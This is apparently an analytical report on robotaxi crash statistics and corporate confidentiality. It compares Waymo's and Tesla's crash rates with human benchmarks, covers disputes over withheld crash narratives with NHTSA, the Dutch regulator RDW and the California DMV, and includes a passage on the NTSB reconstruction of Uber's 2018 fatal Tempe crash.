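Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and 35 percent below in San Francisco, but about 4 percent above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, a rate of 3.6 per million miles with an interval from 0.4 to 13. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark. That measure is narrower than the institute's, but the result suggests that the higher rate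 in Austin was due to chance.

Cruise's crashes look worse than Waymo's in some respects. The researchers judged 35 percent of all Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to require a police report, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Among driverless crashes that serious, 29 percent of Cruise's were side-on "T-bone" collisions, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. Cruise's car was the main contributor, or possibly so, in 22 percent of its crashes in this group, and Waymo's car in 16 percent.

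This doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often per mile, because a high share of serious crashes could mean more serious crashes or fewer minor ones. The two companies also drove in different places. Of these crashes, 78 percent of Cruise's and 39 percent of Waymo's were in San Francisco, and 88 percent of Cruise's and 48 percent of Waymo's were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Cruise's mileage would have shown whether its crash rate was higher, but the different roads would still have made it harder to tell why.

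#### Limits and recommendations

The authors consider their study's main weakness to be that reading the narratives required subjective judgment. Nearly all the narratives had some text missing, and companies had withheld a few completely. The comparison areas also don't match perfectly, because Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other places around the bay. Federal estimates of human mileage for 2024 fell sharply in Phoenix and rose sharply in San Francisco, possibly because of a data error or a change in state reporting. The authors could not adjust for time of day, and they warn that the result may not hold for other companies or for cities Waymo enters later.

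The study is mostly independent of Waymo, but the company supplied the mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

The paper describes its method as unsustainable because people cannot keep reading every crash narrative as fleets grow. It recommends that NHTSA require mileage by month and place, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. It also recommends that NHTSA mark the best record of each crash, use the same injury scale as police, record who or what was driving just before impact, and forbid companies from withholding entire narratives. Because "minor damage" can mean almost anything, the paper also recommends standard codes for damage.

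In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The study appeared in July, two months after NHTSA decided to renew its order without adding mileage to the data companies must report. Waymo told Axios that it supported the recommendations (*Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*). Waymo has little to lose from them, since it already publishes its mileage, which is the most important number.

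### Waymo's figures and the objections to them

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance in the institute's study. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was 0.29, compared with a benchmark of 1.61. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95 percent lower than the benchmark, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

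Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 its benchmark predicted. For front-to-rear crashes, it had 88 compared with a predicted 169. This reduction is much smaller, perhaps because the car in front can do little about a careless driver behind it.

Waymo also claims, according to Axios, that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the figures for serious injuries and some narrower measures, such as crashes that injure pedestrians, but not for crashes in general. Waymo's cars had police-reportable crashes about a third as often as human drivers in the institute's study, and injury crashes a little under a fifth as often in Waymo's own data.

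The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks differ by about that much. Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense neighbourhoods where its cars drive. That weighting is reasonable, and the wider area used by Teoh and colleagues may well understate Waymo's advantage there. But the 90 percent reduction that Waymo reports for the city depends on the company's model of local risk as well as on its crashes.

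Another objection is that fewer people can get hurt when a Waymo car is empty, as it was in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as crashes that injure someone. This is a good answer, but empty seats must still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

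The average human driver is also fairly easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo has tested part of this with the insurer Swiss Re, using liability claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars made little difference. Neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. Waymo says good mileage figures are also lacking for taxi drivers, who might be the most natural comparison.

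Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which its own car wasn't touched, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. It therefore misses crashes in which a robotaxi swerves and causes two other cars to collide. Waymo's totals also combine every version of the software. About 19 percent of the miles came from the latest quarter, so if the injury rate had doubled that quarter, the overall rate would have risen by only about a fifth. Regulators watching for a bad update need quarterly figures, which outsiders can calculate from Waymo's current and past downloads.

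### Tesla's 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident

The July 2026 claim that Compton reported, of 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose it meant no crash serious enough to report to police. At the institute's human rate of 4.06 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.38 × 4.06, or about 1.5, over that distance. Their chance of having none would be e^(−1.5), about 21 percent. At the human rate for Austin alone, 3.48, it would be 27 percent.

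Average drivers would therefore have about a one in five chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash. A crash-free record over that distance is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, because the one-sided 95 percent upper bound for zero events is about 3 divided by the miles driven. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did better than human drivers.

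If "notable" meant a crash with an injury, the claim is even weaker evidence. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would be more likely than not to cover the distance without one.

Tesla's driverless cars had crashed by then. Motorhead, the newsletter critical of Tesla, found in the federal files that they had about three crashes a month from May to July, so at least six came before the July claim. Tesla may have been right to think them trivial, but it did not define "notable", so nobody outside the company could check.

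The 380,000 miles were also a small part of the service. Customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, the great majority with a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows robotaxi mileage only as a chart of cumulative paid miles, for a service that includes San Francisco Bay Area rides with a safety driver. Dividing driverless crashes by that total would make the crash rate look far too low. Paid miles also leave out the distance a taxi drives empty between customers, which would push the estimated rate up.

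### Fourteen crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles

Earlier in 2026, critics had used Tesla's crashes to reach the opposite conclusion. The company had reported 14 crashes in Austin in about eight months, and journalists estimated that its taxis had driven around 800,000 miles, which makes about 17.5 crashes per million miles. EVXL described this in a headline as four times the human rate.

Allowing only for chance, the interval for this rate is 9.6 to 29, well above 4.06. The mileage estimate and the decision to count every crash are weaker parts of the calculation. The table shows the rate per million miles if the mileage estimate was a quarter too high or too low, and if all 14 crashes, seven or only three were serious enough to report to police. Three of 14 is about the share that the institute found among earlier crashes.

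| Miles driven | All 14 crashes | 7 crashes | 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| 800,000 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The same 14 reports could mean that Tesla's taxis crashed nearly six times as often as human drivers or slightly less often. The right-hand column is probably too favorable to Tesla, however, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began. Tesla's reports should therefore leave out the most trivial bumps, and a larger share of the remaining crashes should be serious. While Tesla withheld its narratives, nobody could read the 14 accounts and sort them as the institute had sorted Waymo's.

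A safety monitor was also aboard for most of these miles. Monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so a passenger could not use the rate to judge the risk of riding without a monitor.

### The newest Tesla figures

By late November 2026, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's reports through September, 24 of them in cars without a monitor. The mileage is more certain than it was in February. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By the end of that month, the total was nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres), according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

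Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or 12 per million, with an interval of 7.7 to 18. Nobody has filtered these crashes by severity, so comparing that rate with the human rate of 4.06 would repeat the error in the first row of the Waymo table. The rate would be 6 if half the crashes were serious enough for a police report and 2.6 if 22 percent were, so it could still be above or below the human average.

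The comparison with Waymo is more informative. Waymo's unfiltered rate from 2021 to 2024 was 7.4 crashes per million miles, under an older rule that required companies to report more minor crashes than Tesla has to. Tesla's rate is higher despite the narrower rule, so its driverless cars probably crashed more often than Waymo's. This is tentative because the institute excluded incidents off public roads from Waymo's count of 372, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's 24. Removing a quarter of Tesla's crashes, as the institute did with its sample, would lower Tesla's rate to 9 per million miles.

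Based on Tesla's mileage, its driverless cars may have crashed less often per mile even as their monthly crash count rose. Driverless crashes went from about three a month to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead concluded that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than miles. But the driverless cars had about nine crashes up to the end of July, when they had probably driven around half a million miles, and 15 in the next 1.5 million or so. That would be a fall from about 18 crashes per million miles to 10, though with so few crashes it could easily be luck.

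The same question about which crashes count applies to Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab, which had crashed eight times in two months, according to news reports in November. Loynds (2026) gave the total in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four of the crashes happened in driverless taxi service, at about 5 mph or less, and that both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver. A crash rate for the taxi service should include those four crashes and exclude the two injury crashes.

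Better estimates should now be possible. By mid-October, Tesla's taxis were driving more miles without monitors each week than in the whole period covered by the July claim. Human drivers would have two or three police-reported crashes over that weekly distance. Tesla began publishing weekly mileage in October, and a few months of this data could support a reasonably precise crash rate if outsiders can also read the crash narratives. The 10 million miles that Kothari reported in December are less useful because they may include supervised driving.

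### Do open programs crash less?

Waymo discloses more than Tesla and probably has the lower crash rate, but two companies are far too few to show that disclosure caused the difference. The other companies can't yet be added to the comparison. Crash rates are hardest to determine for the companies that disclose least, and even for Zoox, which is fairly open about individual crashes, IIHS had no mileage from which to calculate a rate.

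The most likely explanation for the pattern is selection, since companies with good records have more reason to publish them. Waymo's history fits this. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars crashed 64 percent less often than human drivers. Waymo opened its data hub seven years later, so the hub cannot have caused that result. It's not a clean test, because those cars had safety drivers and California already required crash reports.

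Careful management could also make a company both more open and safer. A company that investigates every crash, however minor, will have good data to publish, and it may fix more faults whether or not it publishes that data.

The companies also differ in how and where their cars drive, and in age and fleet size. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, while Tesla's taxi service is less than two years old. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated Tesla's fleet at 1,000 vehicles in October, about a quarter the size of Waymo's. A larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner and gives its engineers more to learn from. It also produces narrower confidence intervals, so a large company can advertise a statistically convincing result years before a small one.

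Whether a human supervises the car also matters. In the institute's data, robotaxis with a driver aboard struck the other party in 1 of 41 serious crashes, compared with 11 of 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. The two groups involve different companies and roads, but the gap is consistent with human supervisors catching many of the software's mistakes. A company that kept its supervisors could therefore look safer than a more open rival that had removed them.

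To tell whether disclosure affects safety or a company's safety record affects what it discloses, researchers would need disclosure to change for some other reason, such as a new law. They could then compare crash rates before and after the law took effect, at companies it covered and companies it didn't, as economists have done with disclosure laws in other industries. The crash data should come from insurance claims or police records, because a disclosure law can change what companies report even if it doesn't change how their cars drive.

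California's 2026 rules, which require companies to report their mileage monthly, would be hard to use for such a test. A company that fixes a fault because of its California reports will probably also send the new software to its cars in Texas, so the Texas cars make a poor comparison group. Comparing different companies avoids that problem, but there are very few to compare. Tesla, the obvious company to compare with Waymo, cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, as Motorhead notes.

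The test would also need a lot of miles. Suppose disclosure cut Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes by a fifth, from 1.28 per million miles to 1.02. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 275 million miles before disclosure and as many after it. Even at Waymo's 2026 pace of 3.9 million miles a week, each period would take about 16 months, during which the company would replace its software several times and enter new cities.

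An experiment that randomizes types of fault, such as unexplained hard braking, might be more practical. NHTSA could collect full reports from every company, publish those on a random half of the fault types, and withhold the rest for a year. If companies repaired the published faults sooner, disclosure would be the likely reason. But the agency would have to keep known hazards from the public, which would be hard to justify if somebody got hurt.

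## What Tesla and Waymo withheld as confidential

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. That month it released all 17, so outsiders could check their guesses against the company's own accounts. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison, though nobody has run an experiment on the effects of secrecy. Tesla still withholds the narratives for crashes in its customers' cars. Waymo is open about crashes, but it once went to court to keep part of a permit application secret.

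### The legal test

Federal rules (Part 512) let a company ask NHTSA to keep documents confidential. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, the company must send a full version with the confidential passages marked, a redacted version for the public, a certificate, and a letter giving its reasons. It can also claim that a whole document is confidential, as Tesla did in August 2025 with its answer to follow-up questions in a defect investigation. The public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a memo stating that the answer has no public version.

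Anyone can request the withheld material under the Freedom of Information Act, but NHTSA may refuse under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped an older requirement to show substantial competitive harm and held that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. However, Congress had added a separate condition in 2016 that an agency must reasonably foresee harm from disclosure to withhold information. A federal court in *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026) repeated an earlier description of this condition as an "independent and meaningful burden".

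In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter of November 21, Tesla said competitors could use its answers to improve their own software and their methods of investigating incidents, and "nefarious actors" could use them to "smear Tesla's brand for the sake of notoriety". It asked for secrecy "in perpetuity". Less than three weeks later, Tesla sent a second *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) in a different investigation, with largely the same wording, so its argument seems to depend little on what either file contained. Tesla isn't unusual in asking for permanent secrecy during an investigation, as Ford has done so too.

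The two harms in Tesla's letter deserve different weight. A rival that copies Tesla's methods benefits from work it did not pay for. Tesla also loses money when a customer reads about a crash and chooses another taxi, but that customer may have made a better decision.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for data on crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. On March 25, 2026, the judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's narratives and version information. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge expected their release to cause competitive harm. NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on whether Tesla's cars were within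 their operational design domain would cause such harm, and it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information.

Under the judge's reasoning, a company that has never released a narrative has a stronger claim to secrecy than one that has released many. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the judge considered how Tesla customarily treats such information and disregarded industry practice, so it did not count against Tesla that other carmakers publish their narratives. The judge also found that NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests, which gave the company reason to rely on continued secrecy.

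### Before May 2026

Even a redacted robotaxi report gave the month, the city, the car's speed, what it hit and how severe any injury was. In July 2025, for example, a Tesla in Austin hit a fixed object at 8 mph and somebody suffered a minor injury, but nothing public explained why the car was heading for the object.

Without the redacted details, outsiders relied on the crash count. In February 2026 the blogger DSHR (2026) repeated an estimate by Electrek, an electric-car news site, of one crash every 57,000 miles and called the numbers appalling. Electrek suspected that other drivers had caused many of the crashes but could not check. It later complained, in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, that the redactions had let critics and supporters "project whatever narrative they wanted" onto the data.

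### The 17 narratives

Tesla released the narratives by filing new versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claim. They cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all of which happened in Austin and involved a Model Y with a safety monitor aboard. The table sorts the crashes by what the narratives describe.

| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 | An SUV, a car, a pickup truck and a motor scooter hit it from behind; a pedicab clipped its mirror; a city bus sideswiped it |
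| The software drove into a fixed or parked object | 6 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a curb |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| Other | 3 | An SUV hit the Tesla from behind as it crept forward at 2 mph; a car reversed into it in a parking lot; a dog ran into it |

One of the curb strikes may not belong in this category, because the car touched the curb while pulling over after uneven pavement had punctured a tire.

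The narratives corrected some beliefs in Tesla's favor. They showed that most of the 17 crashes were not cases of the software driving into something. The cars were moving slowly or not at all, and EVwire's *Full Tesla Robotaxi crashes Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* gives their average speed as 5.9 mph. Tesla reported two minor injuries, one of which involved a hospital. The person hurt in that crash was the safety monitor of the car creeping forward at 2 mph. The other was probably also a monitor, since the car had no passengers. The narratives also let outsiders start to sort Tesla's crashes by severity, as the insurance institute had sorted Waymo's.

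The narratives don't quite support Electrek's later, stronger claim that most of the crashes were rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers. Other road users caused eight of the 17, counting the SUV and the reversing car in the last row. In another eight, Tesla's software or its remote operator drove into something. The remaining crash involved the dog. The narratives do support Electrek's narrower claim that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, since the software drove into something in only six.

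Those two crashes were the most important discovery. In July 2025 a robotaxi had stopped at the side of a street and did not move on, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, and drove over the curb into the fence. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and an operator drove straight into the barricade.

Tesla had already told lawmakers that its remote operators could drive cars at under 10 mph, according to Samaa TV's *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas*. Tesla said this let them move an awkwardly placed car without waiting for emergency responders or field staff. The public therefore knew that remote driving was possible, but not that it had caused crashes. Both crashes happened at close to 10 mph.

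The redactions had hidden this hazard particularly well because Tesla's reports left the driver-type field blank or listed a person inside the car. A reader of the redacted July report would naturally have blamed the software for hitting the fence, when the software had stopped and a person was driving. The remedies also differ, because retraining operators, lowering their speed limit or giving them a better view might prevent such crashes but would not help software that fails to notice a chain.

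The software itself had trouble with small or awkward objects. It touched the pole and one of the curbs while reversing, and the car's mirrors hit the trailer hitch and the tow truck. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, but the narratives don't show whether the car failed to detect these objects or misjudged its distance from them.

### Later filings

Tesla kept its later robotaxi narratives public. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the next batch, which covered four crashes from May and June. In Houston, a remote operator trying to get a stopped robotaxi out of a dead-end road drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. For the first time in 22 reports, Tesla listed the driver as remote, so readers could find crashes involving remote drivers without reading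 the narratives.

In Dallas, a robotaxi turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance. A robotaxi in Austin had done the same at 6 mph eight months earlier. Two low-speed crashes are weak evidence of a repeated fault, but crash reports should help people notice such faults. The redacted reports would have listed each crash as a collision with a fixed object, without mentioning the chain.

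In the other two crashes, both in Austin, an SUV and a construction truck reversed into Tesla's cars. Tesla's narrative of the SUV crash describes its car as having stopped, but the coded field on the same form lists it as backing up. A published narrative is still the company's version of events, and outsiders cannot resolve such a contradiction without video or sensor data.

Electrek observed that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because interventions that go well produce no crash report. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot calculate how risky remote driving is. The number of known crashes involving remote intervention has grown, however. The May release included two, and Motorhead had found five by late November.

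Waymo, by contrast, told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that it relied on remote assistance when cars got stuck and had not used remote driving. As an exception, a specially trained employee can prompt a stuck car to move at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles, but Waymo said nobody had done this outside training. This suggests that a robotaxi service can manage without remote driving, although Waymo's cars have blocked streets while waiting for help.

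The open narratives can also make a crash look less alarming. A September report from Dallas lists a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalization. According to its narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care.

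Hazards that have not yet caused a crash have to be found without crash reports. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, providing three links to social media video. NHTSA had no crashes on file for that problem when it opened a review of the petition on October 9.

### Whether the predicted harm appeared

Seven months after the release, there is no public sign of the commercial harm Tesla predicted, and its robotaxi service has kept growing. Waymo, which had published its narratives all along, built the larger national fleet. The 17 accounts also contain so little engineering detail that a rival would learn almost nothing from them about how Tesla's software works. One, for example, describes a mirror touching a trailer hitch.

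This is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless. Tesla might have grown faster without the release, and a few lost customers or a small gain for a competitor would be hard to detect. Publishing the narratives also doesn't test Tesla's argument about software versions, which a rival could use to see whether crashes became more or less common after an update. That argument is stronger because Tesla pays for the testing that shows which versions work.

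Tesla also chose what to release. Companies presumably find it easier to publish accounts of low-speed bumps than of deaths, so the mild reaction to these 17 narratives doesn't show how much Tesla would be harmed by publishing accounts of the fatal crashes in its customers' cars. It is too early to tell whether publication has made the robotaxis safer. The Dallas car hit the chain in the same month as the release.

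The release did show that secrecy can hurt the company that keeps the secret. For most of a year, Tesla let people judge its robotaxis by the number of crashes, which made the robotaxis look worse than the details of those crashes did.

### Driver-assistance crashes

The remaining redactions cover far more crashes, and much more serious ones. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (FSD is short for Full Self-Driving) attributes nearly 4,000 crashes to Tesla, about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 crash reports. Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of them and almost always redacts the software version and the operational design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives.

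Tesla's large share does not show that its system is more dangerous. Electrek believes Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers. Tesla may also learn of more crashes, since other carmakers can miss even fatal ones, as Ford did in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

Electrek's reporters have tried to work around the redactions by matching crashes in the public files to news coverage of fatal accidents. The files still give each crash's city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time. The reporters convert the time from Coordinated Universal Time to local time and compare it with the time police gave in the coverage. They then confirm that the city, vehicle and death match, and check that no other crash that month fits.

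By October 15, 2026, they had matched nine fatal crashes, all of which news reports had presented as ordinary accidents, without mentioning driver assistance. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road and its driver died. Police suggested a medical episode, while Tesla's report listed driver assistance as engaged at 104 mph, a speed not previously public. In Moraine, Ohio, where a car killed a motorcyclist, news coverage had not identified the car as a Tesla.

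Two of the matches may point to a common fault. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck ran into the back of a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of an interstate, killing the car's driver. Within weeks, a driver died in much the same way on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Tesla reported that both cars were at 0 mph with driver assistance engaged. Florida troopers said they could not explain why the first car had stopped. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons. The software may have stopped the cars by mistake or because a driver had become unresponsive, and these causes would call for very different repairs. Outside Tesla, only NHTSA can read the narratives that might show which happened.

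The matches establish less than Electrek sometimes implies. The federal order's 30-second window leaves open the possibility that the driver took over before the collision. The method also finds only crashes that local news covered in enough detail. Still, it has used publicly downloadable files to recover facts that the police, reporters and possibly the families of the dead did not have.

### The inquiry into late reports

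Tesla also sent some crash reports to NHTSA late. The agency opened an inquiry, AQ25002, after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. In a letter dated September 25, 2025, it asked Tesla to explain more than 120 reports. For some of them, Tesla had given its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what that meant, who had found each crash and when.

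NHTSA was also concerned about early information suggesting that a faulty communications component in some cars might have delayed news of crashes. It had received allegations, too, that Tesla had not reported crashes with driver assistance engaged that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims. A communications fault could be an honest mistake, but unreported customer claims would be harder to excuse because someone at Tesla would already have had the information.

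Late reports weaken NHTSA's early warning of defects. They also mislead the public, because recent months look safer than they were. For example, Electrek's reporters identified a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, from news coverage, but it did not appear in the federal files until the next monthly release.

Tesla sent its first answers in this inquiry with its November 21 letter, which warned about nefarious actors. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the marked material because disclosure would reveal how it finds and investigates incidents. But the inquiry is about how Tesla finds incidents, so the public may never learn why the reports were late, even if NHTSA is satisfied with the explanation. In October 2026, Electrek described the investigation as still open.

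Tesla continued to withhold information it gave regulators from the public after the robotaxi release in May. In March, it had requested confidentiality for data on eight reported crashes (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). In November, it gave NHTSA answers to 21 questions about the Cybercab and how the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The public version of those answers contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

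### Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority

In Europe, Tesla sought secrecy before regulators approved its system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and then pressed for its adoption across the European Union. Other member states will use RDW's analysis to make their own decisions, but RDW refuses to publish it.

Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* describes emails between Tesla and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, that Reuters obtained. From late 2024, Tesla pressed RDW to keep every document from the safety review confidential. In April 2025, it asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one of them. RDW says it withheld the material on its own initiative to protect Tesla's business secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to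 release data on FSD.

Outsiders have reason to want the file because Tesla had given RDW and other European regulators American figures that made the system look safer than it was. The figures compared Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with a national rate that included milder crashes, and Tesla's cars with an American fleet more than 12 years old on average. RDW says it did not rely on these figures and tested the system extensively itself. That may well be true, but Oliver Carsten, who studies transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks the public should be able to see the tests.

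RDW could publish its test methods and results without releasing Tesla's source code or designs. Keeping the whole file secret protects Tesla's technology, but it also prevents the public from scrutinizing the regulator's judgment.

### Waymo's 2022 lawsuit

Waymo has also fought to keep safety information from the public. In early 2021 it applied to the California DMV for a permit to deploy its cars and marked parts of the application as confidential. That October, someone whose name is not public requested the records under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied redacted copies, then released a little more after the requester challenged some of the redactions. The DMV told Waymo it would release everything unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued the DMV in January 2022.

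Waymo's lawsuit against the California DMV was over its permit application and its answers to follow-up questions, though CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues The California DMV To Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) called the material crash data. The redacted passages described how the cars carry out basic driving tasks and how they interact with Waymo's support staff. They also covered the emergency backup system and the company's procedures for assessing collisions and correcting their causes.

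On January 31 a judge temporarily blocked the release. The DMV then told the court it did not oppose a longer order, and nobody else appeared to argue for disclosure. On February 22 the judge granted a preliminary injunction in the Sacramento County Superior Court case *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The judge had seen no evidence of either and thought Waymo was very likely to win.

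Waymo won easily, and Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identifies the requester's absence as a key factor. The judge found that delay would not harm the other side, but nobody had come to court to argue that it would. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would weigh Waymo's secrets against evidence that the public needed them for safety.

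Waymo had a better case for secrecy than Tesla had for withholding its robotaxi crash narratives. A competitor could save years of work with a detailed account of how a car handles difficult conditions, but not with an account of a car hitting a chain. Waymo's procedures for assessing collisions also matter to the public, though. Its crash reports describe what happened, and the procedures would help readers judge whether it investigates crashes properly.

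The passages about support staff covered the subject on which Tesla's narratives were later most revealing. Waymo disclosed some of its own arrangements for such staff in 2026, four years after the injunction, in a letter answering questions from Senator Markey.

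## What investigators found at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

The disputes over Tesla's crash narratives and Waymo's permit application concerned documents that regulators could already read. In three other cases, regulators themselves lacked important facts. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

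### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in its test cars in San Francisco. It refused to apply for a state permit, arguing that it didn't need one because an employee supervised each car. The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. A California permit would have required Uber to report its collisions and disengagements. Uber got a California permit in 2017, but by March 2018 it also had 40 cars and 254 operators at its center in Tempe, Arizona, and Arizona had never required it to submit an application or a safety plan.

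On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can recommend safety changes but not impose them, investigated the crash for 20 months. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

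The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still or travelling along the next lane.

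| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
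| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph could have stopped in time only if it had started braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching the woman. The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

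For the next second, the software held off braking. Uber had programmed this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

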